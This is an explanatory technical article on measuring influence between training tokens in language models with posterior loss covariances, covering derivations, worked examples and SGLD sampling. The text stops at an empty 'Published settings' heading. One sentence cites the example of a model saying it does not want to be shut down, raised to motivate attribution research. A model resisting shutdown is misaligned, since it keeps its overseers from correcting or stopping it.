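# Measuring influence between training tokens and model components with posterior covariances

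## What it means for one training token to influence another

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token of a text. Tokens are the words, word fragments and punctuation marks into which software splits a text before the model processes it. Developers train the model on a large body of writing, and what it does well or badly depends on what that writing contained. In training data attribution, researchers study this dependence by looking for the training examples behind a given behaviour of a trained model. These examples are often whole documents or images, but they can also be single tokens.

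One way to relate two tokens is to make many slightly altered copies of the trained network, record each copy's loss on both tokens, and check whether the two losses rise and fall together. The measure is the covariance of the two losses with its sign reversed. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls it the local Bayesian influence function, or Bayesian influence for short.

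### Predicting the next token

At each position in a text the model takes in everything so far, the context, and gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The per-token loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Take the sentence "The bridge (see map) fell." with made-up probabilities of a plausible size:

| Next token | Probability | Loss |
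|---|---|---|
| bridge | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| ( | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| see | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| map | 0.04 | 3.22 |
| ) | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| fell | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| . | 0.40 | 0.92 |

A token that the model predicts with certainty has loss zero, and each halving of the probability adds about 0.69. The closing bracket has almost no loss, because an open bracket makes it likely. The opening "The" has no loss, since nothing precedes it. The seven losses add up to 22.09, the loss on the whole sentence.

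"Token" here means one occurrence in one context, so the same word on two pages counts as two tokens with two losses. Each token is first a target for the model to predict and then part of the context for the tokens after it. Anthropic's paper *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) separates these roles by splitting a text into a series of prediction problems, each with its own context and target. Bayesian influence concerns a training token's role as a target. Giving a token more weight in training means penalising the model more for failing to predict it in that context, without changing the text.

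### Weights, components and mechanisms

A network's weights are the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Pythia-2.8B, a public language model that several of the experiments use, has about 2.8 billion of them. For a fixed text, the loss on each token is a function of the weights.

The gradient of a loss lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Training consists of many small steps against the gradient. A step that lowers the loss on one token may also lower the loss on another, which is a crude kind of influence. It doesn't account for the rest of the training data, on which some weight changes raise the loss more than others.

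The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, captures that resistance. It has one row and one column per weight and describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and estimated the influence of each training image on a test image of a 7. Every training 7 appeared to help when they left the Hessian out, but many turned out to do harm when they included it. For Pythia-2.8B, the full matrix would have nearly eight billion billion entries, so in practice nobody computes it in full.

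A component is any chosen subset of the weights, usually an attention head. Each layer of a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, has several heads. At every position, each head computes which earlier positions are relevant and copies information from them. *Towards Spectroscopy*, a 2026 paper on language models, defines a susceptibility for each pair of a component and a token in context, a number that measures how the component responds to that token.

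A mechanism is a computation that a model performs with some of its weights on a class of inputs. In the induction circuit, the best-known example in language models, one attention head marks each position with the token before it. A head in a later layer uses those marks to find where the current token occurred earlier, then raises the probability of the token that followed it there.

Three tokens will serve as a running example.

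- Token A is the second "Quill" in "Harlan Quill sold the mill, and Harlan Quill left."
- Token B is the second "lattice" in "The zinc lattice bent until the zinc lattice broke."
- Token C is the closing bracket in the sentence about the bridge.

A and B are induction tokens, because each completes a phrase that appeared earlier in its own text. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) used pattern matching to sort the tokens of ordinary text into classes such as induction tokens and closing delimiters. Some tokens fell into several classes and some into none. These labels are based only on the text, so they don't show whether the model uses its induction circuit for both A and B. It might predict a famous surname from memory, for example.

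### Two questions about a pair of tokens

The older question is which training tokens made the model better or worse at predicting a given token. Koh and Liang framed this as how a prediction would change if a particular training point had been absent. *Influence functions*, a post introducing Anthropic's work, gives the example of a model that says it does not want to be shut down. The model may have learned this as a generally good strategy for reaching some goal, or its training text may simply have contained many passages in which AIs say such things. Knowing which training examples mattered would help to tell which explanation is right.

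For the running example, the provenance question is whether the loss on A would fall if B had been given slightly more weight in training. It might well fall, even though zinc and Harlan Quill are unrelated, because learning to continue a repeated phrase helps the network predict both tokens. The direct test is to retrain the network with more weight on B. Doing this for every token would take too much compute, so researchers estimate the answer from the trained model.

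The newer question, about mechanism, is which tokens the model handles in the same way. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) call this functional coupling in *The Loss Kernel* and distinguish it from attribution. Attribution runs from a training example to a behaviour, whereas coupling has no direction and applies equally well to two tokens the model never saw in training.

Covariance is evidence on both questions, though of different strength.

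### Covariance and correlation

Suppose four altered copies of the network give these losses on A and B (invented numbers again):

| Weight sample | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 1.0 |

To get the covariance, we subtract each column's mean from its losses, multiply the two differences in each row, add up the products and divide by one less than the number of samples. The products are 0.03, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.03. They sum to 0.30, and dividing by three gives a covariance of 0.10. The Bayesian influence is therefore −0.10. In this convention, a negative influence means that extra weight on one token should lower the loss on the other.

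If the bracket C has losses of 0.24, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.24 in the same four samples, its covariances with A and B are both exactly zero. The weight changes that raise the loss on the two repeated phrases have no consistent effect on the bracket's loss.

Covariance grows with the size of the swings in loss. If the loss on B moved twice as far from its mean in every sample, its covariance with A would double, although the pattern would be the same. Kreer and colleagues warn that tokens with very variable losses can dominate the raw scores. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations removes this effect and gives the correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1. For A and B the correlation is 0.95, but four samples are far too few to trust that figure.

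For provenance, the link to covariance is a mathematical identity under conditions that a trained network meets only approximately. For mechanism, the link is looser. Adam and colleagues prove that if two groups of inputs depend on separate sets of weights, the covariance between the groups is zero. But zero covariance doesn't prove that the weights are separate, because positive and negative effects can cancel. Two tokens can also have covarying losses because they share general-purpose weights, such as those that turn the network's last internal state into probabilities, even when the computations that distinguish the tokens have little in common.

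A high correlation between two tokens may not mean that they share a mechanism, since Adam and colleagues doubt that real networks keep their mechanisms in separate weights. They describe their results as showing correlation, not causation, and recommend the method for generating hypotheses. Kreer and colleagues found high correlations in Pythia-2.8B between "She" and the French "elle", and between "3" and "three". These correlations do not identify a shared mechanism, though it is natural to suspect one. In their slides for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, Kreer and colleagues still list what the method can teach about a model's internal structure under limitations.

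### A distribution over weights

The useful altered copies are those that perform about as well as the original network. Large random changes to every weight would raise the loss on nearly all tokens at once, which would reveal little about how one token influences another.

Adam and colleagues start from the set of all weight settings whose training loss is within a small margin of the trained model's. A hard boundary is difficult to work with in millions of dimensions, so they replace it with a probability distribution over weights in which settings with lower training loss are more probable. The distribution also favours settings close to the trained weights, because the aim is to study this particular network and not every network that would do equally well. It is called the local posterior, after the Bayesian term for the distribution over possible explanations once the data have been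 taken into account. They draw the copies from it using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a noisy variant of gradient descent.

Ordinary training produces one setting of the weights. Researchers apply the posterior afterwards as a probe, so using it doesn't imply that the network was trained in a Bayesian way. Researchers have not settled how closely the Bayesian picture matches what ordinary training does, and Lee and colleagues call this the main theoretical gap in their framework.

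### Why neural networks are singular

The Hessian has another problem besides its size. A tiny network with one hidden unit and two weights, *a* and *b*, illustrates it. The network multiplies its input by *a*, replaces any negative result with zero (ReLU), and multiplies by *b*. An input of 3 gives an output of 3 when *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, and also when *a* = 2 and *b* = ½. Multiplying one weight by any positive number and dividing the other by the same number leaves every output unchanged, so a curve of weight settings makes identical predictions.

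Suppose the only training example has input 1 and target 1, and the loss is half the squared error. At *a* = *b* = 1 the Hessian is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If *a* increases slightly and *b* decreases by the same amount, the curvature in that direction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. Inverting the Hessian would require dividing by this zero, so it has no inverse, which the classical influence function needs.

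A model is singular if its weights can move in some direction without changing its predictions. Language models have such directions too. In an attention head, for instance, doubling the weights that prepare the information for copying and halving those that write the result leaves the head's output unchanged. These directions are not a problem for the covariance, because moving only along one of them changes no per-token loss and so adds nothing to the covariance. The preference for settings near the trained weights keeps the samples from drifting away along these directions.

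### Where the method comes from

Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed a measure of how much each data point contributes to a fitted regression. It applies to models of full rank, in which the data determine every coefficient, so it does not cover singular models. Koh and Liang brought influence functions to neural networks in 2017. Their derivation assumed a strictly convex loss, with a single lowest point, but they reported useful estimates on networks that violate the assumption. *Influence functions* quotes the Anthropic paper's statement that earlier work had found the method inaccurate for modern networks. The covariance approach developed separately. Giordano, Broderick and Jordan (2017), in *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes*, showed that the sensitivity of a posterior average to a small change in the model generally equals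 a posterior covariance, and traced versions of this result back to Diaconis and Freedman in 1986. They computed sensitivities to obtain covariances that their approximation method otherwise got wrong. Kreer and colleagues, in a paper first circulated in 2025, restricted the posterior to the neighbourhood of one trained network, which made the covariance usable for language models trained without Bayesian methods.

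## Deriving influence as a covariance, and its relation to the Hessian formula

Both the Hessian formula and the covariance describe how giving one training token slightly more weight in the training loss changes the loss on another token. The classical derivation, which gives the Hessian formula, treats the trained network as the single best setting of the parameters and finds how the extra weight shifts it, while the Bayesian derivation, which gives the covariance, finds how the extra weight changes a probability distribution over parameter settings. The two results nearly agree for a simple statistical model with plenty of data, but for a neural network the Hessian formula may be undefined even though the covariance is still defined.

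### The classical formula

Let $L(w) = \sum_k \ell_k(w)$ be the training loss, summed over training tokens, and let $w^*$ be the weights that minimise it. Write $g_i$ for the gradient of token $i$'s loss and $H$ for the Hessian of $L$, both at $w^*$. Let $f(w)$, with gradient $g_f$, be the quantity of interest, usually the loss on another token.

Give token $i$ an extra weight $\delta$, so that training minimises $L + \delta \ell_i$. The minimum moves to a new point $w^*(\delta)$, where the gradient of the new objective is zero:

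$$\nabla L(w^*(\delta)) + \delta\, \nabla \ell_i(w^*(\delta)) = 0$$

Differentiating with respect to $\delta$ and then setting $\delta = 0$ gives $H \frac{dw^*}{d\delta} + g_i = 0$, so the weights move at the rate $-H^{-1} g_i$. By the chain rule, $f$ then changes at the rate

$$\mathrm{IF}(i, f) = -\,g_f^\top H^{-1} g_i$$

Reading the formula from right to left, we start with the token's gradient, which acts as a push on the weights. The inverse Hessian converts this push into a movement of the weights, which is large in directions where the training loss is nearly flat and small where it curves sharply. The gradient of $f$ then converts the movement into a change in $f$.

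For example, suppose a model has one weight $w$ and two training examples, with losses $(w-1)^2/2$ and $(w-3)^2/2$. The total loss is lowest at $w = 2$, where its Hessian is 2 and the gradients of the two losses are 1 and −1. The influence of the first example on the second is $-(-1)\cdot\tfrac12\cdot 1 = +\tfrac12$. It is positive because upweighting the first example moves $w$ towards 1, which raises the loss on the second.

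The derivation rests on several assumptions:

- The loss has continuous second derivatives. A network with ReLUs violates this at the kinks.
- $w^*$ is an exact minimum. Developers usually stop training before the gradient reaches zero.
- $H$ is invertible. The implicit function theorem needs this to guarantee that one nearby minimum exists and moves smoothly as $\delta$ changes.
- The change in weight is small. The formula gives a slope at $\delta = 0$, whereas deleting a token means $\delta = -1$, so a prediction about deletion extends a straight line.

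For one token among billions, the last assumption is probably the least worrying. The invertible Hessian is the hardest to repair.

### From a single optimum to an average

Now replace the single optimum with a distribution. With a prior $\pi(w)$ over the weights, and token $i$ carrying extra weight $\delta$, the posterior is

$$p_\delta(w) = \frac{1}{Z(\delta)}\, e^{-L(w) - \delta \ell_i(w)}\, \pi(w), \qquad Z(\delta) = \int e^{-L(w) - \delta \ell_i(w)}\, \pi(w)\, dw$$

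In place of $f$ at the optimum, take the average of $f$ over this posterior:

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[f] = \frac{1}{Z(\delta)} \int f(w)\, e^{-L(w) - \delta \ell_i(w)}\, \pi(w)\, dw$$

The weight $\delta$ appears both in the integral and in $Z$. Differentiating the integral brings down a factor $-\ell_i(w)$ and contributes $-\mathbb{E}[f \ell_i]$. Differentiating $1/Z$ contributes $+\mathbb{E}[f]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_i]$, because $Z'(0)/Z(0) = -\mathbb{E}[\ell_i]$. Adding the two gives

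$$\left.\frac{d}{d\delta}\, \mathbb{E}_\delta[f]\,\right|_{\delta=0} = -\big(\mathbb{E}[f \ell_i] - \mathbb{E}[f]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_i]\big) = -\mathrm{Cov}(f, \ell_i)$$

This identity is exact if the integrals are finite and we can differentiate under the integral sign, which are mild conditions. It doesn't require the weights to be at a minimum, and it uses no second derivatives.

However, the identity gives the change in the average of $f$ over a distribution of networks, rather than the change in $f$ for one particular network after retraining. Kreer and colleagues defend this substitution by citing recent work by Mlodozeniec and colleagues on distributional training data attribution. Training is random, since the initial weights and the order of the data differ between runs, so it makes sense to ask how the whole distribution of trained networks shifts when the data change. Bayesian influence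 is the shift in the mean of $f$ for one specific distribution, the posterior.

### The local posterior

The posterior over all weight settings is intractable for a neural network, so Kreer and colleagues replace the prior with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. With the inverse temperature included, the local posterior is

$$p(w) \propto \exp\!\Big(-\beta L(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\, \lVert w - w^* \rVert^2\Big)$$

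Here $w^*$ is simply the trained network, whether or not it is an exact minimum, and it stays fixed when a token's weight changes.

The localization strength $\gamma$ is the precision of the Gaussian, the inverse of its variance in each direction. It keeps the samples near the Gaussian's center and also ensures that the posterior exists. In the small network with weights $a$ and $b$, the loss is zero all along the curve $ab = 1$, which extends to infinity. With a flat prior, the integral of $e^{-L}$ along this curve is infinite, so there is no posterior and the covariance is undefined. With any positive $\gamma$, the Gaussian factor makes the integral finite.

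The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how heavily the distribution penalises loss. It acts like $1/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the margin that bounds the set of low-loss weights. Adam and colleagues prove that, up to a known factor, the average of a quantity under $e^{-\beta L}$ is the Laplace transform of that quantity's integral over the low-loss set. Since the Laplace transform is invertible, averages at all values of $\beta$ contain the same information as integrals at all margins.

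Because $L$ is a sum over $n$ training tokens, $\beta L$ equals $n\beta$ times the average loss. Kreer and colleagues tune $n\beta$ as a single number because the effective data size in ordinary training may not be $n$.

The inverse temperature $\beta$ also adds a factor to the identity. If extra weight $\delta$ on token $i$ is added before the loss is multiplied by $\beta$, the exact derivative with respect to $\delta$ is $-\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, \ell_i)$. Kreer and colleagues define the influence as minus the covariance, without the $\beta$. The factor is the same for every pair of tokens, so it does not change rankings or correlations. It matters only for predicting the size of a change in loss.

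For language models the identity applies one token at a time, since it is possible to put extra weight on a single term of a text's summed loss. The influence of token $s$ in text $i$ on token $s'$ in text $j$ is

$$\mathrm{BIF}\big((i,s),(j,s')\big) = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell_{i,s},\, \ell_{j,s'}\big)$$

In the running example, the influence of B, the second "lattice", on A, the second "Quill", is minus the covariance of their losses over the local posterior. Covariances add, so the influence of one text on another is the sum of the token influences over all pairs with one token from each text. The score between two documents can therefore be near zero because strong token influences of opposite sign cancel.

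The identity also holds for a token that is not in the training set. Raising its weight from zero to $\delta$ adds the same term $\delta\ell_i$ to the exponent, and the derivative at zero is again the covariance.

### The sign

The minus sign comes from the exponent, which contains minus the loss. Extra weight on token $i$ makes parameter settings with a high $\ell_i$ less probable. If another token's loss tends to be high at the same settings, its average falls. A negative influence therefore means that token $i$ helps the model predict the other token, and a positive influence means that settings with a low loss on one tend to have a high loss on the other.

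Statisticians usually write the same result with log-likelihoods, which are minus the losses, and then the sign is positive. Iba (2023), in *W-Kernel and Its Principal Space for Frequentist Evaluation of Bayesian Estimators*, gives it as

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_i}\, \mathbb{E}^w[A] = \mathrm{Cov}\big[A,\ \log p(x_i \mid \theta)\big]$$

where $w_i$ is now the weight on observation $x_i$, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $A$ is any quantity that depends on them. The two forms agree, since replacing a log-likelihood with a loss flips the sign of the covariance once.

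The influence of a token on itself is minus the variance of its loss, so to first order, extra weight on a token never raises its own average loss. Because covariance is symmetric, the influence of token A on token B equals the influence of B on A. The classical formula has the same symmetry because the Hessian is a symmetric matrix. The choice of which token to treat as data is therefore all that distinguishes the training token from the affected token. The influence value doesn't indicate which token the model learned from first.

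### Expanding the covariance under a Gaussian approximation

Near a minimum, the training loss looks approximately like a quadratic bowl, $L(w) \approx L(w^*) + \tfrac12 \Delta^\top H \Delta$ with $\Delta = w - w^*$. Substituting this into the local posterior, with $\beta = 1$ for now, turns it into a Gaussian centred on $w^*$ with covariance matrix

$$\Sigma = (H + \gamma I)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. In the appendix to their paper, Kreer and colleagues then expand both losses as Taylor series in $\Delta$ and work out the covariance term by term:

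- The two linear terms, $g_f^\top \Delta$ and $g_i^\top \Delta$, have covariance $g_f^\top \Sigma\, g_i$.
- A linear term and a quadratic term have covariance zero, because the odd moments of a centred Gaussian vanish.
- The two quadratic terms have covariance $\tfrac12 \mathrm{tr}(H_f \Sigma H_i \Sigma)$, where $H_f$ and $H_i$ are the Hessians of $f$ and of token $i$'s loss, and the trace tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

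Putting these together,

$$-\mathrm{Cov}(f, \ell_i) \approx -\,g_f^\top (H + \gamma I)^{-1} g_i \;-\; \tfrac12\, \mathrm{tr}(H_f \Sigma H_i \Sigma) \;-\; \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0$, the leading term is exactly the classical influence function. With $\gamma > 0$, it is the dampened version that people use in practice when the Hessian has no inverse, which adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to $H$. Dampening is equivalent to adding a quadratic penalty for moving away from $w^*$, and the localization term in the local posterior is the same penalty. At other temperatures, $\Sigma$ becomes $(\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1}$, and multiplying the covariance by $\beta$ gives the classical formula with dampening $\gamma/\beta$. Doubling both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ therefore leaves the dampening unchanged but makes the higher-order terms smaller.

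The trace term accounts for the change in the posterior's width when an example is given more weight, as the one-weight example shows. Under a flat prior, the posterior in that example is Gaussian with mean 2 and variance ½. The linear terms contribute −½ to the covariance of the two losses and the quadratic terms contribute +⅛, for a total of −⅜, so the Bayesian influence is +⅜. Differentiating the average loss on the second example with respect to the weight on the first gives the same two parts. Extra weight on the first example shifts the posterior mean towards 1, which raises the average loss on the second at a rate of ½. It also narrows the posterior, which lowers that loss at a rate of ⅛. The classical formula gives +½ because it includes only the shift in the mean.

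The difference between the covariance and the Hessian formula becomes negligible next to the leading term as data accumulate, provided the model is not singular and the gradients are not zero. If the training set grows by a factor of 100 with the same mix of examples, $H$ also grows by a factor of 100, so the leading term shrinks by a factor of 100 and the trace term by a factor of 10,000. Other terms, such as the covariance between the linear part of one loss and the cubic part of the other, are of the same order as the trace term. The true posterior is also never exactly Gaussian, and the correction for this is of the same order.

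### Worked example: three tokens and two weights

Take a model with two weights and the Hessian

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Three tokens have loss gradients (2, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 1). The gradients from the rest of the training data cancel these, so the model is at a minimum. For simplicity, the three losses are linear in the weights, which makes the leading term exact under the Gaussian.

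With $\gamma = 0$, the matrix $\Sigma$ has ¼ and 1 on its diagonal. The losses have these variances and covariances:

- Token 1 has variance $2^2 \cdot \tfrac14 = 1$.
- Token 2 has variance $2^2 \cdot \tfrac14 + 1^2 \cdot 1 = 2$.
- Token 3 has variance $1^2 \cdot 1 = 1$.
- Tokens 1 and 2 have covariance $2 \cdot 2 \cdot \tfrac14 = 1$, and so do tokens 2 and 3, since $1 \cdot 1 \cdot 1 = 1$.
- Tokens 1 and 3 have covariance 0.

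Token 2 therefore has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{1 \cdot 2} = 0.71$ with each of the other two. With $\gamma = 1$, the diagonal of $\Sigma$ becomes ⅕ and ½, and the same arithmetic gives covariances of 0.8 and 0.5, and correlations of 0.78 and 0.62.

| | Tokens 1 and 2 | Tokens 2 and 3 | Tokens 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, γ = 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Correlation, γ = 1 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0 |
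| Correlation, γ = 10 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Cosine of the gradients | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0 |

The last row contains the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which ignores the Hessian. By that measure token 2 is much closer to token 1, because its gradient is twice as large along the first weight as along the second. But the training loss is steeper along the first weight, so the posterior spreads only half as far in that direction, and with $\gamma = 0$ the two effects cancel. As $\gamma$ grows, the localization term dominates the Hessian, $\Sigma$ approaches a multiple of the identity, and the correlations approach the cosines. Kreer and colleagues use the raw inner product of gradients, GradSim, as a baseline that discards curvature. A local posterior with a very large $\gamma$ is close to that baseline, up to normalization.

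Tokens 1 and 3 have zero covariance at every $\gamma$ because each depends on its own weight and the Hessian has no off-diagonal entries to couple the two weights. This is a special case of the zero-covariance theorem for separate weights. If the off-diagonal entries were 1, the gradients would still be at right angles, but with $\gamma = 0$ the covariance would be −⅔ and the correlation −0.5. Improving one token would then make the other worse, and the gradients alone don't show this effect.

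### Why the expansion breaks down for neural networks

The Gaussian approximation is justified by the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which guarantees that the posterior approaches a Gaussian as data accumulate, but only for regular models. Adam and colleagues call a model regular at a setting of the weights if its Fisher information matrix is positive definite there. This matrix measures how quickly the model's predicted probabilities change as the weights move in each direction, so it is positive definite when they change at a nonzero rate in every direction. Neural networks of virtually any architecture are not regular.

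At a minimum, a positive $\gamma$ makes $H + \gamma I$ invertible, so the Gaussian is always defined, but it may still approximate the local posterior poorly. In a direction where the Hessian is zero, the Gaussian's variance is $1/\gamma$ however much data there is. The trace term and later terms then need not shrink as the training set grows, so truncating the series is no longer justified.

In the network with weights $a$ and $b$, the flat direction at $a = b = 1$ raises $a$ and lowers $b$ by the same amount. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the Gaussian has a standard deviation of 10 in that direction. One standard deviation out, $a$ is about 8.07 and $b$ about −6.07, so the network outputs −49 where the target is 1, and the loss is 1,250. The low-loss region is a curve, but the Gaussian spreads along its tangent line. Such points are therefore typical under the Gaussian, although the true local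 posterior gives them almost no probability. If $\gamma$ is large enough, the distribution stays where the line and curve nearly agree, and the expansion is reasonable again. The theory does not specify in advance how large $\gamma$ must be for a given network.

### Worked example: a loss with no curvature at all

Suppose a model has one weight $w$, outputs $w^2$, and is trained on two examples, both with target 0. If each example's loss is half the squared error, $w^4/2$, the total training loss is $w^4$. At the minimum, $w = 0$, the gradients of both losses and the Hessian are zero. The classical formula therefore gives $0 \cdot \tfrac10 \cdot 0$, which is undefined. Adding a dampening term $\gamma$ to the Hessian gives $0 \cdot \tfrac1\gamma \cdot 0 = 0$, so the estimated influence is zero for any $\gamma > 0$.

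The Bayesian influence can be computed without any such modification. Under a flat prior, the posterior is proportional to $e^{-w^4}$. Changing variables to $u = w^4$ gives a density proportional to $u^{-3/4} e^{-u}$, a gamma distribution with shape ¼ and variance ¼. Each loss is $u/2$, so the covariance of the two losses is $\tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac14 = \tfrac1{16}$, and the influence is $-\tfrac1{16}$.

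Direct differentiation confirms this. With extra weight $\delta$ on the first example, the training loss is $(1 + \delta/2)\,w^4$, and the average of $w^4$ becomes $\frac{1}{4(1+\delta/2)}$. The average loss on the second example is half of that,

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell_2] = \frac{1}{8\,(1 + \delta/2)}$$

and its derivative at $\delta = 0$ is $-\tfrac1{16}$.

The Gaussian expansion is inaccurate here even with localization. Its first nonzero term pairs the two fourth-order parts and equals $24/\gamma^4$. With $\gamma = 1$, the estimated covariance is 24, but numerical integration over the true local posterior gives about 0.038.

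Because the exact response to $\delta$ is known here, we can check how well the slope predicts the effect of removing the first example, which means setting $\delta = -1$. The average loss on the second example then rises from ⅛ to ¼, but the slope predicts a rise to only 3/16. Iba also gives a second-order formula, in which the second derivative is a third-order covariance, the average product of three quantities after subtracting each one's mean. Here it equals 1/16, and adding half of it moves the prediction to 7/32, closer to the true value of ¼.

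Here, though, the two losses are identical, so extra weight on the first example only increases the total weight of the data, which narrows the posterior. Iba also uses a centred covariance, which subtracts the average covariance over all observations. It measures the effect of raising one example's weight while lowering all the weights slightly to keep the total fixed, and in this example it is exactly zero. In a large network, part of the covariance between two tokens may likewise come from draws that are worse on most tokens at once.

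### The same covariance in older statistics

Iba traces the first-order identity to papers on Bayesian sensitivity from the 1990s and 2000s, which examined how much a conclusion depended on particular observations. More recently, statisticians have used it to find out how much an estimate would vary if someone collected the data again.

The jackknife leaves out one observation at a time and recomputes the estimate. The infinitesimal jackknife instead changes each observation's weight by a tiny amount. *Valid standard errors for Bayesian quantile regression with clustered and independent data* (2024) credits this method to Jaeckel (1972) and describes the weights as the number of times each observation appears in a resampled dataset. Such resampling takes a lot of computation for Bayesian models, because each new dataset needs its own long run of sampling from the posterior.

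Giordano and Broderick (2023), in *The Bayesian Infinitesimal Jackknife for Variance*, replace the repeated runs with a covariance from a single run. In one application, they ask how much an election forecast based on 2016 polls would have changed if the pollsters had reached other people. For each of the $N$ observations they compute an influence score, which is $N$ times the posterior covariance between the quantity of interest and that observation's log-likelihood. The variance of these scores across observations estimates $N$ times the forecast's sampling variance. They show that when the quantity of interest is the parameters themselves, each score approaches the inverse of the average curvature times the observation's gradient, which is the classical formula.

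Giordano and Broderick's proof that the estimate converges to the right value assumes a fixed number of parameters, a single best setting and a positive definite curvature matrix. A language model has a fixed number of weights, but many settings of them make identical predictions, so no single setting is best and the curvature matrix is not positive definite. They also argue that the estimate is generally inconsistent when the number of parameters grows with the data, as when a model has a separate parameter for each small group of people. The data never determine those parameters precisely, so the second-order terms do not vanish, although Giordano and Broderick expect the error to be small when the remaining uncertainty is small. The covariance is still the exact slope in such models. For a network with billions of poorly determined weights, there is even less reason to expect the slope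 alone to predict the effect of larger changes to the data.

Iba studies a matrix W that contains the posterior covariance of the log-likelihoods of every pair of observations. Multiplying W by the sample size $n$ gives the W-kernel. W is the same as the loss kernel of Adam and colleagues, except that W uses an ordinary posterior and their kernel uses a local one. Using losses instead of log-likelihoods doesn't change the covariance, because the two minus signs cancel. For regular models with a fixed number of parameters and a weak prior, Iba shows that the W-kernel approaches gradient times inverse Hessian times gradient, with the Hessian averaged over the data.

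W therefore has about as many non-negligible eigenvalues as the model has parameters. When Iba fitted a two-parameter curve to the estimated lifespans of 59 women from ancient Egypt, only two of the 59 eigenvalues were non-negligible. A cubic regression with known noise had four non-negligible eigenvalues. So in a regular model, a small number of patterns accounts for nearly all the influence between observations. The argument uses the inverse Hessian, so it doesn't give such a count for a neural network.

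The diagonal entries of W sum to the total variance of the log-likelihoods, which is also the correction used in WAIC, a model-selection criterion that estimates how well a model will predict new data. The Hessian-based version of this sum is the correction in an older criterion due to Takeuchi, and the two corrections agree for regular models with weak priors. Takeuchi's correction is undefined for singular models because their Hessian has no inverse. Adam and colleagues point out that the variance version still estimates the singular fluctuation, which governs the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data.

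## Sampling the weights and computing the token-by-token matrix

Nobody can compute averages over a language model's local posterior exactly, so researchers estimate the covariances from a few thousand sampled sets of weights. The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose the trained network $w^*$, the weights that may vary, and the tokens to score. The tokens can come from the training data or from anywhere else.
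2. Start several chains at $w^*$. In each one, SGLD changes the weights slightly at every step, using gradients from random batches of training text.
3. At each draw, run the network on all the chosen text and store the loss on every token. This takes only forward passes.
4. Arrange the losses in a matrix with one row per token and one column per draw. Centre each row and multiply the matrix by its own transpose, which gives the covariances of all pairs at once after division by the number of draws minus one.
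5. Normalize by the standard deviations to get the loss correlations.

Kreer and colleagues' pseudocode has an indexing error. It stores draw $t$ of chain $c$ in column $(c-1)C + t$, where $C$ is the number of chains, so later chains overwrite earlier ones. The column should be $(c-1)T + t$, where $T$ is the number of draws per chain.

### The SGLD update

Each step of a chain applies the rule

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{2}\Big(n\beta\,\nabla \hat L_t(w_t) + \gamma\,(w_t - w^*)\Big) + \sqrt{\eta}\;\xi_t$$

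where $\eta$ is the step size, $\hat L_t$ is the average loss on a fresh random batch, and $\xi_t$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers.

The gradient term moves the weights towards lower loss with strength $n\beta$, and the localization term pulls them back towards $w^*$ with strength $\gamma$. With these two terms alone, the chain would do gradient descent and settle near a single point, so the rule injects noise to keep it moving. The injected noise has variance $\eta$, which matches the factor $\eta/2$ on the other terms so that the long-run distribution of the weights approaches the local posterior as $\eta$ goes to zero. The random batch also adds noise to the gradient, which the rule doesn't correct for. But each step multiplies the gradient by $\eta$ and the injected noise by $\sqrt\eta$, so the injected noise dominates when $\eta$ is small.

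To see what the step size does, take one direction in weight space where the average loss is a parabola with second derivative $h$. The local posterior has precision $\kappa = n\beta h + \gamma$ in that direction, so its variance should be $1/\kappa$. Each update multiplies the displacement from the minimum by $1 - \eta\kappa/2$ and adds noise, and the variance settles at

$$\frac{1}{\kappa\,(1 - \eta\kappa/4)}$$

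For small $\eta\kappa$ this is about right. At $\eta\kappa = 1$ the variance is a third too large, and beyond $\eta\kappa = 4$ each step overshoots by more than the last and the chain diverges, so the steepest direction limits the step size. In a flat direction, where $h = 0$, only the localization term pulls the weights back, and a displacement takes about $2/(\eta\gamma)$ steps to decay to roughly a third of its size. Flat directions therefore determine how long the chain has to run. A neural network has both very steep and very flat directions, so any single step size is a poor compromise.

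Preconditioning gives each weight its own step size. The usual variant, RMSprop-SGLD, keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient, divides that weight's step by the square root of the average, and scales the noise to match. Kreer and colleagues got better results with such variants over a wider range of settings. The optimizer that trained the network has often already collected these statistics, and *Guiding Posterior Exploration with Optimizer-Derived Geometry* (2026) reuses them, which removes the warm-up phase a sampler otherwise needs. In its experiments, scaling whole layers was more numerically stable than scaling individual weights. Those experiments averaged the predictions of many sampled networks, so whether the gain carries over to loss covariances is untested.

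### Published settings

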